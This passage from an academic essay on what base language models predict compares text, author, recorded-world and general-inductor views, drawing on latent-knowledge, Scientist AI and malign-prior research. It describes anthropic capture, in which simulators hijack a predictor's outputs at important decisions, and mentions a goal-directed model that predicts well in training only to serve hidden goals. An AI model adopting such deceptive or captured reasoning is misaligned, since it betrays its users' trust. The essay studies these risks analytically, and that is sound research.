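The objection works against the view that a language model is a collection of isolated personalities, but none of the works above defends that view. Andreas includes beliefs about the world in an author's state of mind. He cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on descriptions of laboratory work as evidence that models represent such beliefs. When the researchers changed a model's internal representation of a beaker from full to empty, the model stopped generating instructions to pour the beaker out. One could equally say that the model represents the beaker itself. Marks and colleagues treat personas as one important thing that a model learns alongside facts, arithmetic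 and common-sense physics.

How a model organises its information about the world remains in dispute. It could infer a separate set of beliefs for each author, with no connection between the drought in the farmer's letter and the drought in the hotel owner's. Or it could represent one drought and use it to predict both letters. Separate beliefs may be enough to continue either letter on its own, but they give the model no basis for predicting that the two writers and the rain gauge will usually agree.

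## The view that the model predicts the world as its data recorded it

A model that uses one drought to predict both the farmer's letter and the hotel owner's also has to predict how the drought will show up in each letter, and which letters the newspaper will print. Hubinger and colleagues build their account around the process that turns events into training text, which they call the model's "camera". A more literal name is the observation process. It covers every step from event to token, including who writes about the event, what a publisher accepts, which pages developers collect and filter, and how software splits those pages into tokens.

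### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes a model trained to predict what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera so that the footage looks as if nothing had been touched. Someone who sees only the predicted footage can't tell whether the model expects a theft.

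The model may still represent the theft internally, since that would help it predict the footage from nights when the thief forgets the screen. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge and look for a way to extract it. Hubinger and colleagues ask what people could safely do with a predictor if nobody finds one.

Suppose a skilled thief has spent the night in the vault. There is a 10% chance that he left the diamond alone, a 72% chance that he took it and set up a screen, and an 18% chance that he took it and forgot the screen. The camera shows a diamond in the first two cases. A perfect predictor therefore gives footage of a diamond a probability of 82%, although there is only a 10% chance that the diamond is still there.

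In the morning an inspector opens the vault. The probability that she finds the diamond depends on what we take as given:

P(she finds it | the diamond is there) = 1

P(she finds it | the camera shows a diamond) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.72) ≈ 0.12

The first line conditions on a fact, so it keeps only the cases where the fact is true. The second conditions on an observation, so it keeps every case that could have produced the observation, including the theft with the screen. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind an observation conditional, and they argue that a predictor can be conditioned only on observations. If someone types "The diamond is in the vault" into a base model, the model continues a document that contains this sentence, whether or not the diamond is in the vault.

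Further observations can narrow the gap. Suppose the vault also has a scale under the diamond, and a thief who sets up a screen fools the scale a quarter of the time. If the camera shows a diamond and the scale reads normally, the probability that the diamond is there rises from 12% to 36%. A third sensor that is equally hard to fool, and whose failures are independent of the scale's, would raise it to 69%. The gain is smaller if a thief who can fool one sensor can usually fool the others.

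Hubinger and colleagues recommend the same approach for text. A prompt for a definitive textbook might produce an April Fools' joke, so they suggest adding evidence that the book is real, such as its presence on a website on several days, news coverage and cryptographically signed endorsements. Labels that give each training document's date and web address would help too. But a label is also only an observation, and someone could have faked it or got it wrong.

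### From events to tokens and back

For a language model, the hidden states are the events and people behind a document. Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as inferring which states probably produced the prompt, then predicting what the observation process would record next.

For example, a prompt might open a newspaper story with the sentence "For the third day running, the ferry did not sail." The table shows how often, over ten years, each of three possible causes stopped the ferry for that long, and how often the newspaper wrote about it.

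| Cause | Times in ten years | Share reported | Stories | Probability, given a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 6 | 50% | 3 | 50% |
| Engine trouble | 4 | 25% | 1 | 17% |
| Strike | 2 | 100% | 2 | 33% |

Engine trouble is twice as common as a strike, but a story about the ferry is twice as likely to be about a strike as about engine trouble. A model has to weigh the causes by how often stories report them, then predict what the newspaper would print next in each case. If the newspaper never names the ferry's owner, the model should not predict the name, even if it has learned the name from other documents.

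A model can use back inference to infer earlier events from later ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, if someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. The result also depends on what else the model has learned. If a prompt reports that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A model that had learned that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

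Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple observation conditional on a version of GPT-3.5 that had further training after pretraining. They gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report:" before the heading, after an organisation that works on the problem, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. The longer heading made the model more likely to produce a document that claims success. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the text contains the model's best attempt at a solution. A model of strings could also have learned that technical reports tend to promise results, so the experiment does not favour their account over the text view.

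Unlike the vault's footage, a model's training documents may not arrive in chronological order. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat the date of collection as another hidden state the model must estimate, which makes prompts dated in the future hard to interpret. They also assume that the model treats its observation process as fixed and physical, whereas a general inductor would consider simulated data streams as well.

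### How much of the world a predictor needs

Information theory gives some support to the expectation of Hubinger and colleagues that a model will represent causally distant events only roughly. Suppose that the operators of a dam either open it or keep it shut, which usually determines whether a town floods, which usually determines whether a resident's letter is gloomy or cheerful. Each link fails 10% of the time, and both states are equally common at every stage. If a model can guess the tone of the letter with error rate e, its average saving is

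1 − H(e) bits

where H(e) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. A model that knows about the flood guesses wrong 10% of the time and saves 0.53 bits. A model that knows only about the dam guesses wrong 18% of the time and saves 0.32 bits. If rainfall in the mountains affects the dam with the same reliability, a model that knows only about the rainfall saves 0.20 bits. And a model that already knows about the flood gains nothing from learning about the dam or the rainfall.

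This calculation is for one letter. A national election may be far from most writers' daily lives, but it affects millions of documents, and a model that represents it once can use that representation to predict them all. This may improve prediction more in total than representing one writer's kitchen in detail. How much an event is worth representing therefore depends on how many documents it affects as well as its causal distance from the writer.

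### Prediction as a harder task than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. He asks readers to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether this would take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes. A person can write the line "8051, 83, 97" by multiplying 83 by 97, but a predictor that has seen only "8051" has to factor it to predict the rest.

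The factoring example shows that a perfect predictor could not just imitate the writer's calculation. But the factors follow from the number on the page, so the example is not an argument for representing the world. The results section of a laboratory report is a better example for that purpose. Its writer copied a measurement from an instrument, but a predictor has no instrument and must work out what the reading would have been. In general, whenever writers get information by looking at something, a predictor can lower its loss by representing what they looked at.

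Critics replied that Yudkowsky's title describes what the models are, while his argument is about the task developers train them on. A model trained on a difficult task may not have learned to do it. Lists of factored numbers are so rare that a model could fail on all of them with almost no effect on its average loss. The argument therefore shows what further training could reward, but not how much of the world any existing model represents.

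### Whether modelling is transitive

Some proponents argue more briefly that language models model the world because they model text, and text models the world. The sentence "dogs are mammals" is more common than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Much of the internet also consists of log files, database tables and records of experiments, whose contents depend closely on what happened.

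The argument works only if the model captures the features of text that depend on the world. A model could be fairly good at predicting text because it predicts spelling and grammar very well, yet learn almost nothing about dogs. The gap between predicting text and learning about the world shrinks as the model improves, because a perfect model of the text would contain all the information the text carries about the world.

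But a model of a record can't recover distinctions that the record has lost, so the transitivity argument fails for those distinctions. Suppose the town newspaper prints "wet" for both rain and sleet. Rain and sleet then produce identical reports, and even a perfect model of the newspaper could not tell them apart. A better model or more years of the same newspaper would not help. A different kind of document might, such as the council's accounts, which show how much salt it bought for the roads. Proponents of the transitivity argument accept this limit, and say that the whole of recorded text may fit many possible worlds besides ours and that people leave much of their practical knowledge unwritten.

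The conclusion therefore has to be weaker than the slogan. A very good model of text would distinguish between states of the world as far as the text does, but it might not do this through a separate representation of those states.

### A record of what a society believes

Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, propose that language models learn a "collective world model". In their account, people form private models of their surroundings by perceiving and acting, and they develop a shared language as they try to coordinate those models. A text is then like a sample from the society's joint conclusions about its experience, and a language model trained on many texts learns about the world only through people's interpretations of it.

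They describe two stages:

people's internal states → language → the model's internal states

Taniguchi and colleagues argue that a good model must reproduce the relations among people's concepts, because language is the only channel between people and the model. They give the example of word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier systems used to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "UK" from the one for "London" and adding the one for "France" gives a result close to the vector for "Paris". They say this works because people relate capitals to countries in that way, and their language preserves the relation.

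The difference from Hubinger and colleagues' account matters most when a whole society is wrong. Suppose everyone in the town wrongly believes that it rains more at full moon. On both accounts, a model will continue a letter about the moon with the false belief, because that is what people write. But the newspaper also prints dated reports of rain. A model that represents the weather could use them to learn that the moon makes no difference, and might then predict no extra rain at full moon when continuing the log of a rain gauge. A model that has learned only the town's shared beliefs should predict more rain at full moon in the log as well.

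Records like the rain gauge's log are a problem for the strict version of the hypothesis, because an automatic instrument can add thousands of readings to the training data without anyone forming a belief about them. Taniguchi and colleagues also go too far when they say the model's internal structure must mirror people's. A narrow channel limits what the model can recover but doesn't force the model to recover it in any particular form. They acknowledge that direct evidence for the hypothesis is limited. It is most plausible for subjects where nearly all the text is opinion and hearsay.

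### Whether the inference is literal

Hubinger and colleagues' picture of a model resembles a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilistic links between them), with inference running backwards from observations to hidden states. When they published their account on a forum, a commenter objected that the argument about authors and their surroundings relied on this picture, which the commenter called "extremely strong" and did not expect to be true. The reply was that a model probably contains nothing like a Bayesian network and performs no literal back inference, and that both are "conceptual handles" for thinking about how a predictor might work.

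The concession weakens the account only slightly on ordinary prompts, where an ideal predictor's output equals an average over hidden states however it computes that output. On a prompt unlike any training document, the output need not equal that average. The average also doesn't show how detailed a model's internal representation of distant events is. To support claims about such prompts or about internal representations, Hubinger and colleagues need evidence that real models behave as if they had made the inference, or contain something that functions as the hidden states.

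They define a predictive model of the world fairly loosely. It needs some representation of how the world works that it can update on observations to make predictions, but those predictions can be poor. They think current language models plausibly meet this definition.

### Separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true"

Developers could change the training data, instead of looking for better prompts, so that users can ask about facts directly. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that we usually care more about whether X is true than about whether someone would say X. Adding "only make true statements" to a prompt doesn't solve this problem, because people sometimes lie or make mistakes after such a request, and a model of their text should predict that. Scientist AI would treat the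 truth of a statement as a hidden cause of what people write, and estimate the probability that the statement is true.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the current version. Software would rewrite every record before training. It would state direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts, and turn nearly everything else into a "communication act", which names the speaker, place and date. One of their examples is a claim from the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would contain the true statement that this claim appeared on the society's website in 2025. Whether the Earth is accelerating upwards would remain a hidden variable.

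Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the system must include "x is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the claim. The wording of x is the same in the claim and in the hidden variable, which is meant to let the system combine evidence about x from many speakers and measurements. The trained system takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, gives the example of the system assigning a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. For the same sentence, a base model would give the probability that those words come next in a document.

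The probability that a text reports something can be very different from the probability that it is true. Suppose 80% of days are dry, and a hotel's website reports dry weather on every dry day and on three-quarters of wet ones. A text predictor should assign a 95% probability to the website reporting dry weather. Given such a report, the probability that the day was actually dry is 0.80/0.95, or about 84%, only slightly higher than the 80% without the report. A base model might represent everything needed to calculate both probabilities, but its training gives users a direct way to ask only for the probability of the report.

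Bengio and colleagues also treat the choice of what to record as a variable. Their system would learn from the newspaper's decision to print a report of rain, as well as from the rain itself, and could in principle correct for the newspaper's preference for wet days. But the newspaper's archive alone is consistent with any rate of rain from 18% to 92%, and relabelling its reports would not narrow that range. Bengio and colleagues require the data to become informative enough about the underlying causes as more data accumulate. Where the data fall short, the answer depends on the system's prior assumptions.

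Sorting the records is also harder than the examples suggest. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software must achieve but don't provide a finished method, and the line between the two forms isn't settled. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio counts claims in scientific papers as communication acts. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although most people know this from scientific papers. Sorting adds a step to the observation process, and that step can introduce errors. If the software wrongly marks a claim as a fact, the system will treat it as something that definitely happened.

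The proposal also depends on the system learning to use hidden facts as explanations. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one fact can explain many people's statements more simply than a separate account of each speaker can, but they say the premise needs testing. Similar reasoning supports the idea that a base model represents one drought that explains the contents of many letters. Results from Scientist AI would not test that idea directly, because the proposed predictor does not start from a pretrained language model.

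Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have fully solved the problem of latent knowledge, since a system might contain information that it cannot express in sentences. Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proves a limit on another approach, in which developers train an agent with feedback on its answers. If the feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour, no training strategy guarantees an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that usually work, or methods that examine the agent's internal states.

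## The view that the model weighs every process that could have produced its data

The account based on the observation process assumes that people wrote the training documents and that a developer collected them from the web. A predictor could instead treat the origin of its data as another hidden state. One possible origin is a computer simulation whose operators can change it at any time.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "general inductor" for a predictor that considers many hypotheses about the source of its data, potentially every data-generating procedure a computer could carry out. It uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the hypotheses that fit the data, and its prediction is the weighted average of their predictions. The alternative is a predictor tied to one physical collection procedure, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". It may spread its weight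 over different end dates or page filters, but it gives none to simulated sources, even ones that would produce identical text.

On most prompts the two would make nearly the same predictions. Both should give rain a probability of 69% in the town newspaper's next weather report, because a simulation that has reproduced the archive so far will usually continue to do so. Their predictions diverge when the general inductor gives a lot of weight to a source that is about to stop reproducing the archive.

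### Weighting programs by their length

A general inductor needs a starting weight for each hypothesis. The standard proposal, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, treats each hypothesis as a computer program and weights it by two to the power of minus its length in bits. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

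*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains how to predict with this formula. To predict the symbol after 0101, one compares M(01010) with M(01011). Suppose only two programs matter. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁴ = 16 times the longer one's weight, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17, or 94%. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and later predictions come from the longer one.

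A program's length, and therefore its weight, depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the weights by a bounded factor, but Xu notes that the bound can be very large. The prior also ignores running time, so a program that takes a trillion years gets more weight than a program one bit longer that finishes in a second.

Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly, and a base model doesn't either. The claim is that training might produce a model that does something similar, giving more weight to simpler explanations of its input without settling on a single source for it.

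### Which observation process is simpler to learn

Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the general version is the simplest for a model to learn. They argue that every good predictor needs a detailed representation of the world, so candidate models differ mainly in the rule that connects that representation to the data. If training favours simple solutions, it should favour the shortest rule that works.

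A rule tied to physical collection has to specify the collection procedure and how it extends to unfamiliar cases, such as a world with several similar collections of text, or one where no people are left to collect any. The general rule, which is to find whatever could have produced the input and predict what it would produce next, can be shorter. In the town, the general rule is like "continue whatever record this is". The rule tied to collection is like "continue the newspaper that the library scanned between 2015 and 2022", which is longer but, unlike the first, rules out a forged archive.

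Hubinger and colleagues worry about another candidate, an agent with its own goals that predicts well in training only because doing so serves those goals. It need not store a rule about where its data come from, since it can work out as it goes along which predictions are useful to it. But it does need a way to tell how well it is achieving its goals, and storing that may take as much information as storing the rule would.

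Training may not favor the general rule. A model trained on web pages already represents websites and dates, so specifying "the web up to 2022" may add very little to what it stores. The argument also depends on the model keeping its representation of the world separate from its rule for turning events into text, which a defender of the text view would deny. Experiments by Reizinger and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that training reliably finds the shortest description.

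Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain how real models make this connection, and think only examining the models' internals will settle it. In the meantime, they suggest that developers collect training data as simply as possible, which would shorten the physical rule.

One might also hope that a model would never represent the simulation hypothesis, because doing so doesn't improve its predictions in training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model with a very general method of searching for explanations would come across the hypothesis anyway, so the hope is more reasonable for a model that has learned many specialised methods of prediction.

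### Anthropic capture

Anthropic reasoning is using one's own observations to infer where one probably is, or what kind of observer one is. Hubinger and colleagues call it anthropic capture when a predictor infers that its data come from a simulation and predicts accordingly. Such a predictor might continue an ordinary news story with "and then the world is suddenly altered by the agents who run the simulation". Anyone able to run enough simulations of the predictor could in principle influence its predictions.

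They describe two ways for this to happen. The predictor might assign a high probability to a simulation from the start, whatever the prompt. Or it might initially assign a very low probability to a simulation, until someone enters a prompt that is much easier to explain if the data are simulated. In their example, the prompt reports a convenient result from a true random number generator.

Suppose the predictor gives the simulation hypothesis a prior probability of 10⁻⁶. The prompt has probability 10⁻⁹ in the ordinary world and 10⁻² in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a simulation are

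(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²) / (1 × 10⁻⁹) = 10

A hypothesis that began at one in a million now has odds of 10 to 1 in its favor. The table varies the probability of the prompt in the ordinary world and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Probability of the prompt in the ordinary world | Probability of a simulation, given the prompt |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 91% |

An improbable prompt doesn't by itself raise the odds of a simulation. Any particular page of text is extremely improbable, but it is just as improbable in a simulation that imitates the ordinary world. The calculation depends on the generous assumption that a simulation would produce this prompt with probability 10⁻². Simulators could show a predictor a vast number of things, and few simulators would choose this one. If the probability were 10⁻⁵, the figure in the last row of the table would fall from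 91% to 1%.

The probability for the ordinary world must also include every mundane way the prompt could have arisen. Suppose that 1% of documents are fiction and that a work of fiction contains this prompt with probability 10⁻⁵. Fiction then adds 10⁻⁷ to the total for the ordinary world, a hundred times as much as factual reports. With the original 10⁻² for a simulation, its probability falls from 91% to 9%. A general inductor should therefore conclude, for most strange prompts, that it is reading a story.

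This makes capture hard to recognise from the output. Hubinger and colleagues mention a video that subtly violates the laws of physics, which a model might treat as a scene from an animated film. A predictor tied to the physical web could also treat it that way, because people post animated films and game logs there. But only a general inductor could infer that the whole web it learned from was simulated.

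Even that conclusion affects the model's prediction only if the simulation is about to depart from ordinary events. If the probability of a simulation is 91% and one in a hundred simulations changes something in the next sentence, the probability of such a change is only about 0.9%. However, a strange prompt raises the probability most for simulations whose operators interfere, so one in a hundred may be too low.

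Careful prompting can't remove the risk, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues contrast this with the risk that a model will attribute an impressive document to a dangerous AI. A user can make that less likely by setting the document in a year before such systems existed, but no date rules out a simulation. The user can only limit the simulation risk by avoiding very improbable prompts, which means giving up many of the unusual situations they might want the model to predict.

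### Agents inside the programs

The worry about simulators is older than large language models. Paul Christiano described it in a 2016 post on the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, and Xu expanded on it in 2020. They argue that some programs in the prior contain whole universes, that agents may evolve in those universes, and that some of these agents may want to influence whoever is using the prior.

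Xu lists several programs that could predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates our universe from its beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. It takes an extremely long time to run, but the prior ignores running time. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, this program could be the shortest.

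To show how short such a program might be, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take about 4 bytes in a suitable language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop would take another 8, and an instruction to read off one cell at regular intervals about 2. Allowing for error, Xu puts the total at between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Xu estimates that the data a predictor would have seen before an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information. Every program that still fits the data must be about that long, so including a universe with agents adds comparatively little to its length.

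The agents could also concentrate their efforts, since they gain nothing by influencing a predictor that gives their universe little weight or that nobody uses for anything important. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is worth influencing. By ignoring the other universes and decisions, the agents could multiply their weight where it matters by 10⁹ to 10¹², equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. They would predict accurately until an important decision came up, then change the prediction to suit themselves.

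Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then switches doesn't have to be longer than one that simply predicts correctly, because the agents arrive at the strategy by themselves and nobody has to write the switch into the program. A harder problem for the argument is that the agents can't see what the program prints. They have to guess which part of their universe the program reads, and if they guess wrong, their simulation soon stops matching the data and loses all its weight. Christiano suggests that they would work out the simplest ways to read data from their universe and send their message through many of them at once.

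Cole Wyeth (2025) had been sceptical of the argument but partly accepts it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth compares the length of two explanations. One describes our laws of physics and then has to point to the place where the data were collected, out of all the stars and dust clouds in the universe. The other describes the simulators' universe and points to a simulation inside it. The second pointer is shorter because the simulators are interested only in decision makers, so their simulations are already centred on the right sort of place. Wyeth can't tell whether the shorter pointer makes up for the length of describing the simulators' universe.

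Solomonoff's method is vulnerable to this because it doesn't assume that the predictor is a computer inside the world. On this account, it would give a low prior probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors, and a simulation focused on the robot would explain why they do. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care deeply about worlds they can never visit. The predictor should also slowly learn that nobody is going to interfere, as important moments pass without interference.

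### Limits on computation

No computer can run this method. *Learning Universal Predictors* describes its incomputability as a significant barrier in practice, and lists approximations that researchers have developed. One is the speed prior of Schmidhuber (2002), which favours data that a computer can produce quickly. Schmidhuber objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

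In Xu's description, the speed prior in effect adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This adds 40 bits more to a program that needs 2⁶⁰ steps than to one that needs 2²⁰, which cuts the slower program's relative weight by a factor of about a trillion. That would cancel even the largest advantage that Xu estimates the agents gain by concentrating their efforts. A universe that has to evolve intelligent life before it predicts anything would presumably need far more than 2⁶⁰ steps. Xu mentions Hubinger's counterargument that a fast program may still search for and run another program that uses time less efficiently, and that this second program could be the malign one.

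Readers of Wyeth's post discussed a cruder limit, allowing only programs below a fixed length and running time. One argued that this version still predicts nearly as well as any efficient program within the limits. Another replied that the time limit would exclude a full simulation of our own universe too. The remaining programs would be shortcuts that happen to predict well, and one of them might be a different inductor with its own weighting of hypotheses.

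A trained base model is even further from Solomonoff's method. A standard Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can't simulate a universe until intelligent life appears. Training also adjusts a single set of parameters rather than starting with all programs and eliminating the ones that fail.

These differences rule out the literal version of the argument, in which the predictor contains real agents. They don't rule out a model that reasons about simulators in outline, as people do. A reviewer makes this point in a review posted under Xu's article, arguing that capture requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that directly concern the predictor's own observations, and enough intelligence to estimate what simulators would want. Neural networks might eventually have all of these. A commenter replied that the reviewer is intelligent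 too and hasn't been persuaded by imaginary simulators, so a capable AI might also resist them.

### A simulation argument without the Solomonoff prior

David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that programs and their lengths are a distraction. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity asks it whether the president will be happier with the decision in ten years if humanity fights an alien neighbour or if it gives in to the neighbour's demands. By any normal calculation, the president will be happier if humanity fights.

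But the oracle considers that other civilisations could simulate an oracle facing this decision using few resources. If they run a million simulations for every real case, the oracle's chance of being in the real one is about one in a million. It also infers that most simulators would probably side with the aliens and show a satisfied president only to oracles that recommended giving in. So for nearly all oracles in this position, the accurate prediction is that giving in will turn out well. The real oracle makes the same prediction, and humanity loses territory.

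Matolcsi thinks the mistake was mostly in asking for a probability, when people should have weighted each case by how much depends on it. If the real decision matters a billion times as much as each simulated one, then even with a million simulations, the real case accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake. Anyone deciding on that basis would go by what happens in the real world.

The story shows that capture doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior, because a large number of simulations can have the same effect as a short program. But it does depend on the oracle trying to predict its own observations wherever it is. A commenter pointed out that an oracle designed to give accurate answers to its makers in the real world could ignore its simulated copies. A predictor tied to one physical collection procedure could too. Matolcsi's argument therefore doesn't settle the question about base models.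 As with Hubinger and colleagues, the answer still depends on the kind of observation process that training produces.

Matolcsi concedes that probably none of this will matter in practice, at least in the medium term. When a reader objected that training rewards useful behaviour and would not reward devotion to hypothetical simulators, he agreed that training won't produce oracles like the one in his story.

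### Models that doubt their input

Some behaviour of real models looks a little like the suspicion the theory describes. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5 with further training, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even if nothing else in them pointed to a particular year. But the pattern was erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, and one about midterm elections in a year that had none.

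A model can treat an article as inauthentic without treating the world as simulated. Hubinger and colleagues lean weakly towards the view that the model treated text about the future as fiction. A model that predicts only what appears on the physical web should do the same, since nearly every article there with a future date is fiction, speculation or a mistake.

Suppose a current chat assistant is given today's date in its prompt and responds that it must be in a simulation because the date is later than anything in its training data. This response would be weak evidence about the underlying base model. Developers often train assistants in artificial environments and test them with invented scenarios, so an assistant could learn in later training that odd prompts are usually artificial. That would be a correct inference about its own situation, and it would not require any doubt about where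 the pretraining documents came from. Later training can also change a model's predictions, as it did in the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model's knowledge of its own situation is only minimally relevant to predicting documents, although it matters more when later training rewards the model for its actions. A reader objected that this knowledge should become more useful in pretraining as developers filter their data more heavily. Hubinger agreed that it has some use there, for example in modelling how developers selected the documents, but said that it matters less than in most other kinds of training.

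A test for capture in a base model would have to avoid counting science fiction as evidence. If a prompt describes a series of impossible coincidences and the model continues with the characters discovering that they live in a simulation, the text view explains this, because many stories go that way. It would be stronger evidence if a base model began to predict outside interference in a plain record, such as a rain gauge log, after a run of improbable readings that didn't suggest a story. Even then, the test would have to rule out that the model was just predicting a broken gauge.

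## What the same prompt should elicit on each view

The four views lead to nearly the same prediction on common prompts, but they differ on prompts that are rare or unlike anything in the training data. The table shows what we should expect from a capable base model on each view in five cases. "Recorded world" stands for the view that the model predicts the world as its data recorded it. The entries follow from each view's assumptions, not from experiments.

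| Prompt | Text | Author | Recorded world | General inductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the share of rainy days in the town | The figure that usually follows similar wording | The figure a likely writer believes | The figure a page answering the question would print | Almost the same as for the recorded world |
| A news article dated ten years after the data end | An ordinary article with an odd date | Someone today imagining the future | A page written now or a real forecast, depending on when collection ends | The same two options, with no fixed end date |
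| A page headed as a complete solution to an open problem | The wording that usually follows such headings | What a person who would use that heading would write | The likeliest page with that heading, probably without a solution | The same, with some weight on simulated sources |
| A news report that the town's river ran uphill | More news prose about the river | A satirist, a novelist or a confused reporter | A page that exists because of fiction, a hoax or an error | The same, with a small chance of a simulation that has other laws |
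| A long passage that the model wrote | More of the same, including its quirks | More from whoever writes like that, perhaps an AI | What follows such passages on the web | Possibly the model's own next output |

### The share of rainy days

When predicting a weather report, the model should give rain a probability of 69%, because the newspaper reports rain that often. When asked what share of days are rainy, it instead has to predict a figure that some writer worked out. Suppose 70% of the pages answering such questions come from newspaper readers who counted the reports and got 69%. The other 30% come from the editor of the daily gazette, who knows that the true figure is 20%. An ideal predictor gives "69%" a probability of 0.7 and "20%" a probability of 0.3. It gives almost no probability to 54%, the weighted average, because none of the pages give that figure.

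The views agree on this if the training data contain plenty of such pages. If the data contain none about this town, a model of text would probably use a figure from similar sentences about other towns. A model of authors would give the figure a typical resident believes, which will be too high if residents rely on the newspaper. A model that represents both the weather and the newspaper's habits could work out the true rate, but it should print 20% only if it predicts that the writer knows that rate. So an answer of "69%" is not evidence that a model lacks the true rate.

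### A date beyond the end of the data

On the recorded-world view, the continuation of a future article depends on when the model takes data collection to end. Say that one news page in 100,000 written today carries a date in the future year. Say also that the model gives a probability of one in 1,000 to the page coming from a collection made in that year, when one page in 20 would carry such a date. The odds that the article is genuine are then

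(0.001 × 0.05) / (0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 5

or a probability of about 83%. If the model instead gives the later collection a probability of one in a million, the article is genuine with a probability of only 0.5%. With a strict end date, the probability is zero. Training does little to decide between these numbers, because no training document comes from after the end of the data.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that the text could have been collected later, since developers could train the model further on newer text. Their best guess, though, is that current models mostly predict a counterfactual present, in which someone wrote the article during the training period. The author view implies much the same. A general inductor's hypotheses cover any stream of text that could contain the prompt, including whatever people type into the model after training. It could therefore assign a higher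 probability to a future date, but it could also predict that a user made the article up.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post that builds on the simulator view, gives a more dramatic example. The prompt describes an asteroid about to hit the Earth and introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before the impact. According to the post, a powerful model would account for how society might have changed by then and how soon communications might fail. But every such broadcast on today's web is fiction, so a model that predicts today's web should write something like a scene from a disaster film, even if it could forecast the real event quite well.

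### A page that claims to solve an open problem

A prompt selects continuations by how likely they are, not how good they are. In an example from *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a request for a lot of paperclips should lead to someone buying them in a shop, rather than to an AI devoting itself to making them. Likewise, if a page's heading promises a complete solution to a problem, the most likely page is one that could easily exist today, such as an essay on why the problem is hard.

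The "full solution" prompts of Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this, since the model, text-davinci-003, generated text promising a solution only when the heading included the name of a research group. That model had further training, so the researchers also tried davinci, a base model. It continued the heading as a sentence saying that a full solution "would require a lot of work", and adding the research group's name did not seem to help. The researchers always took the most probable token, and with that setting davinci tends to repeat itself or reproduce memorised passages, so its failure isn't very informative either.

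The result from text-davinci-003 is consistent with the text, author and recorded-world views. A research group that chose such a title would probably have something to propose, and such a report is more likely to exist if the group has made progress. Changing the group's name would better distinguish the views. An invented group with a plausible name should work about as well as a real one on the text view, whereas on the other two the effect should depend on what the model has learned about the group.

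The date of an impressive document also affects its likely source. Hubinger and colleagues compare prompts for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990 the players would have been outstanding people, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a computer. A model that infers a text's source might similarly attribute a brilliant solution to an AI system, and then predict what that system would write. The same could happen on the author view if the possible authors include machines. On the text view, the date affects the prediction only through the wording that usually accompanies it.

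### A report of something impossible

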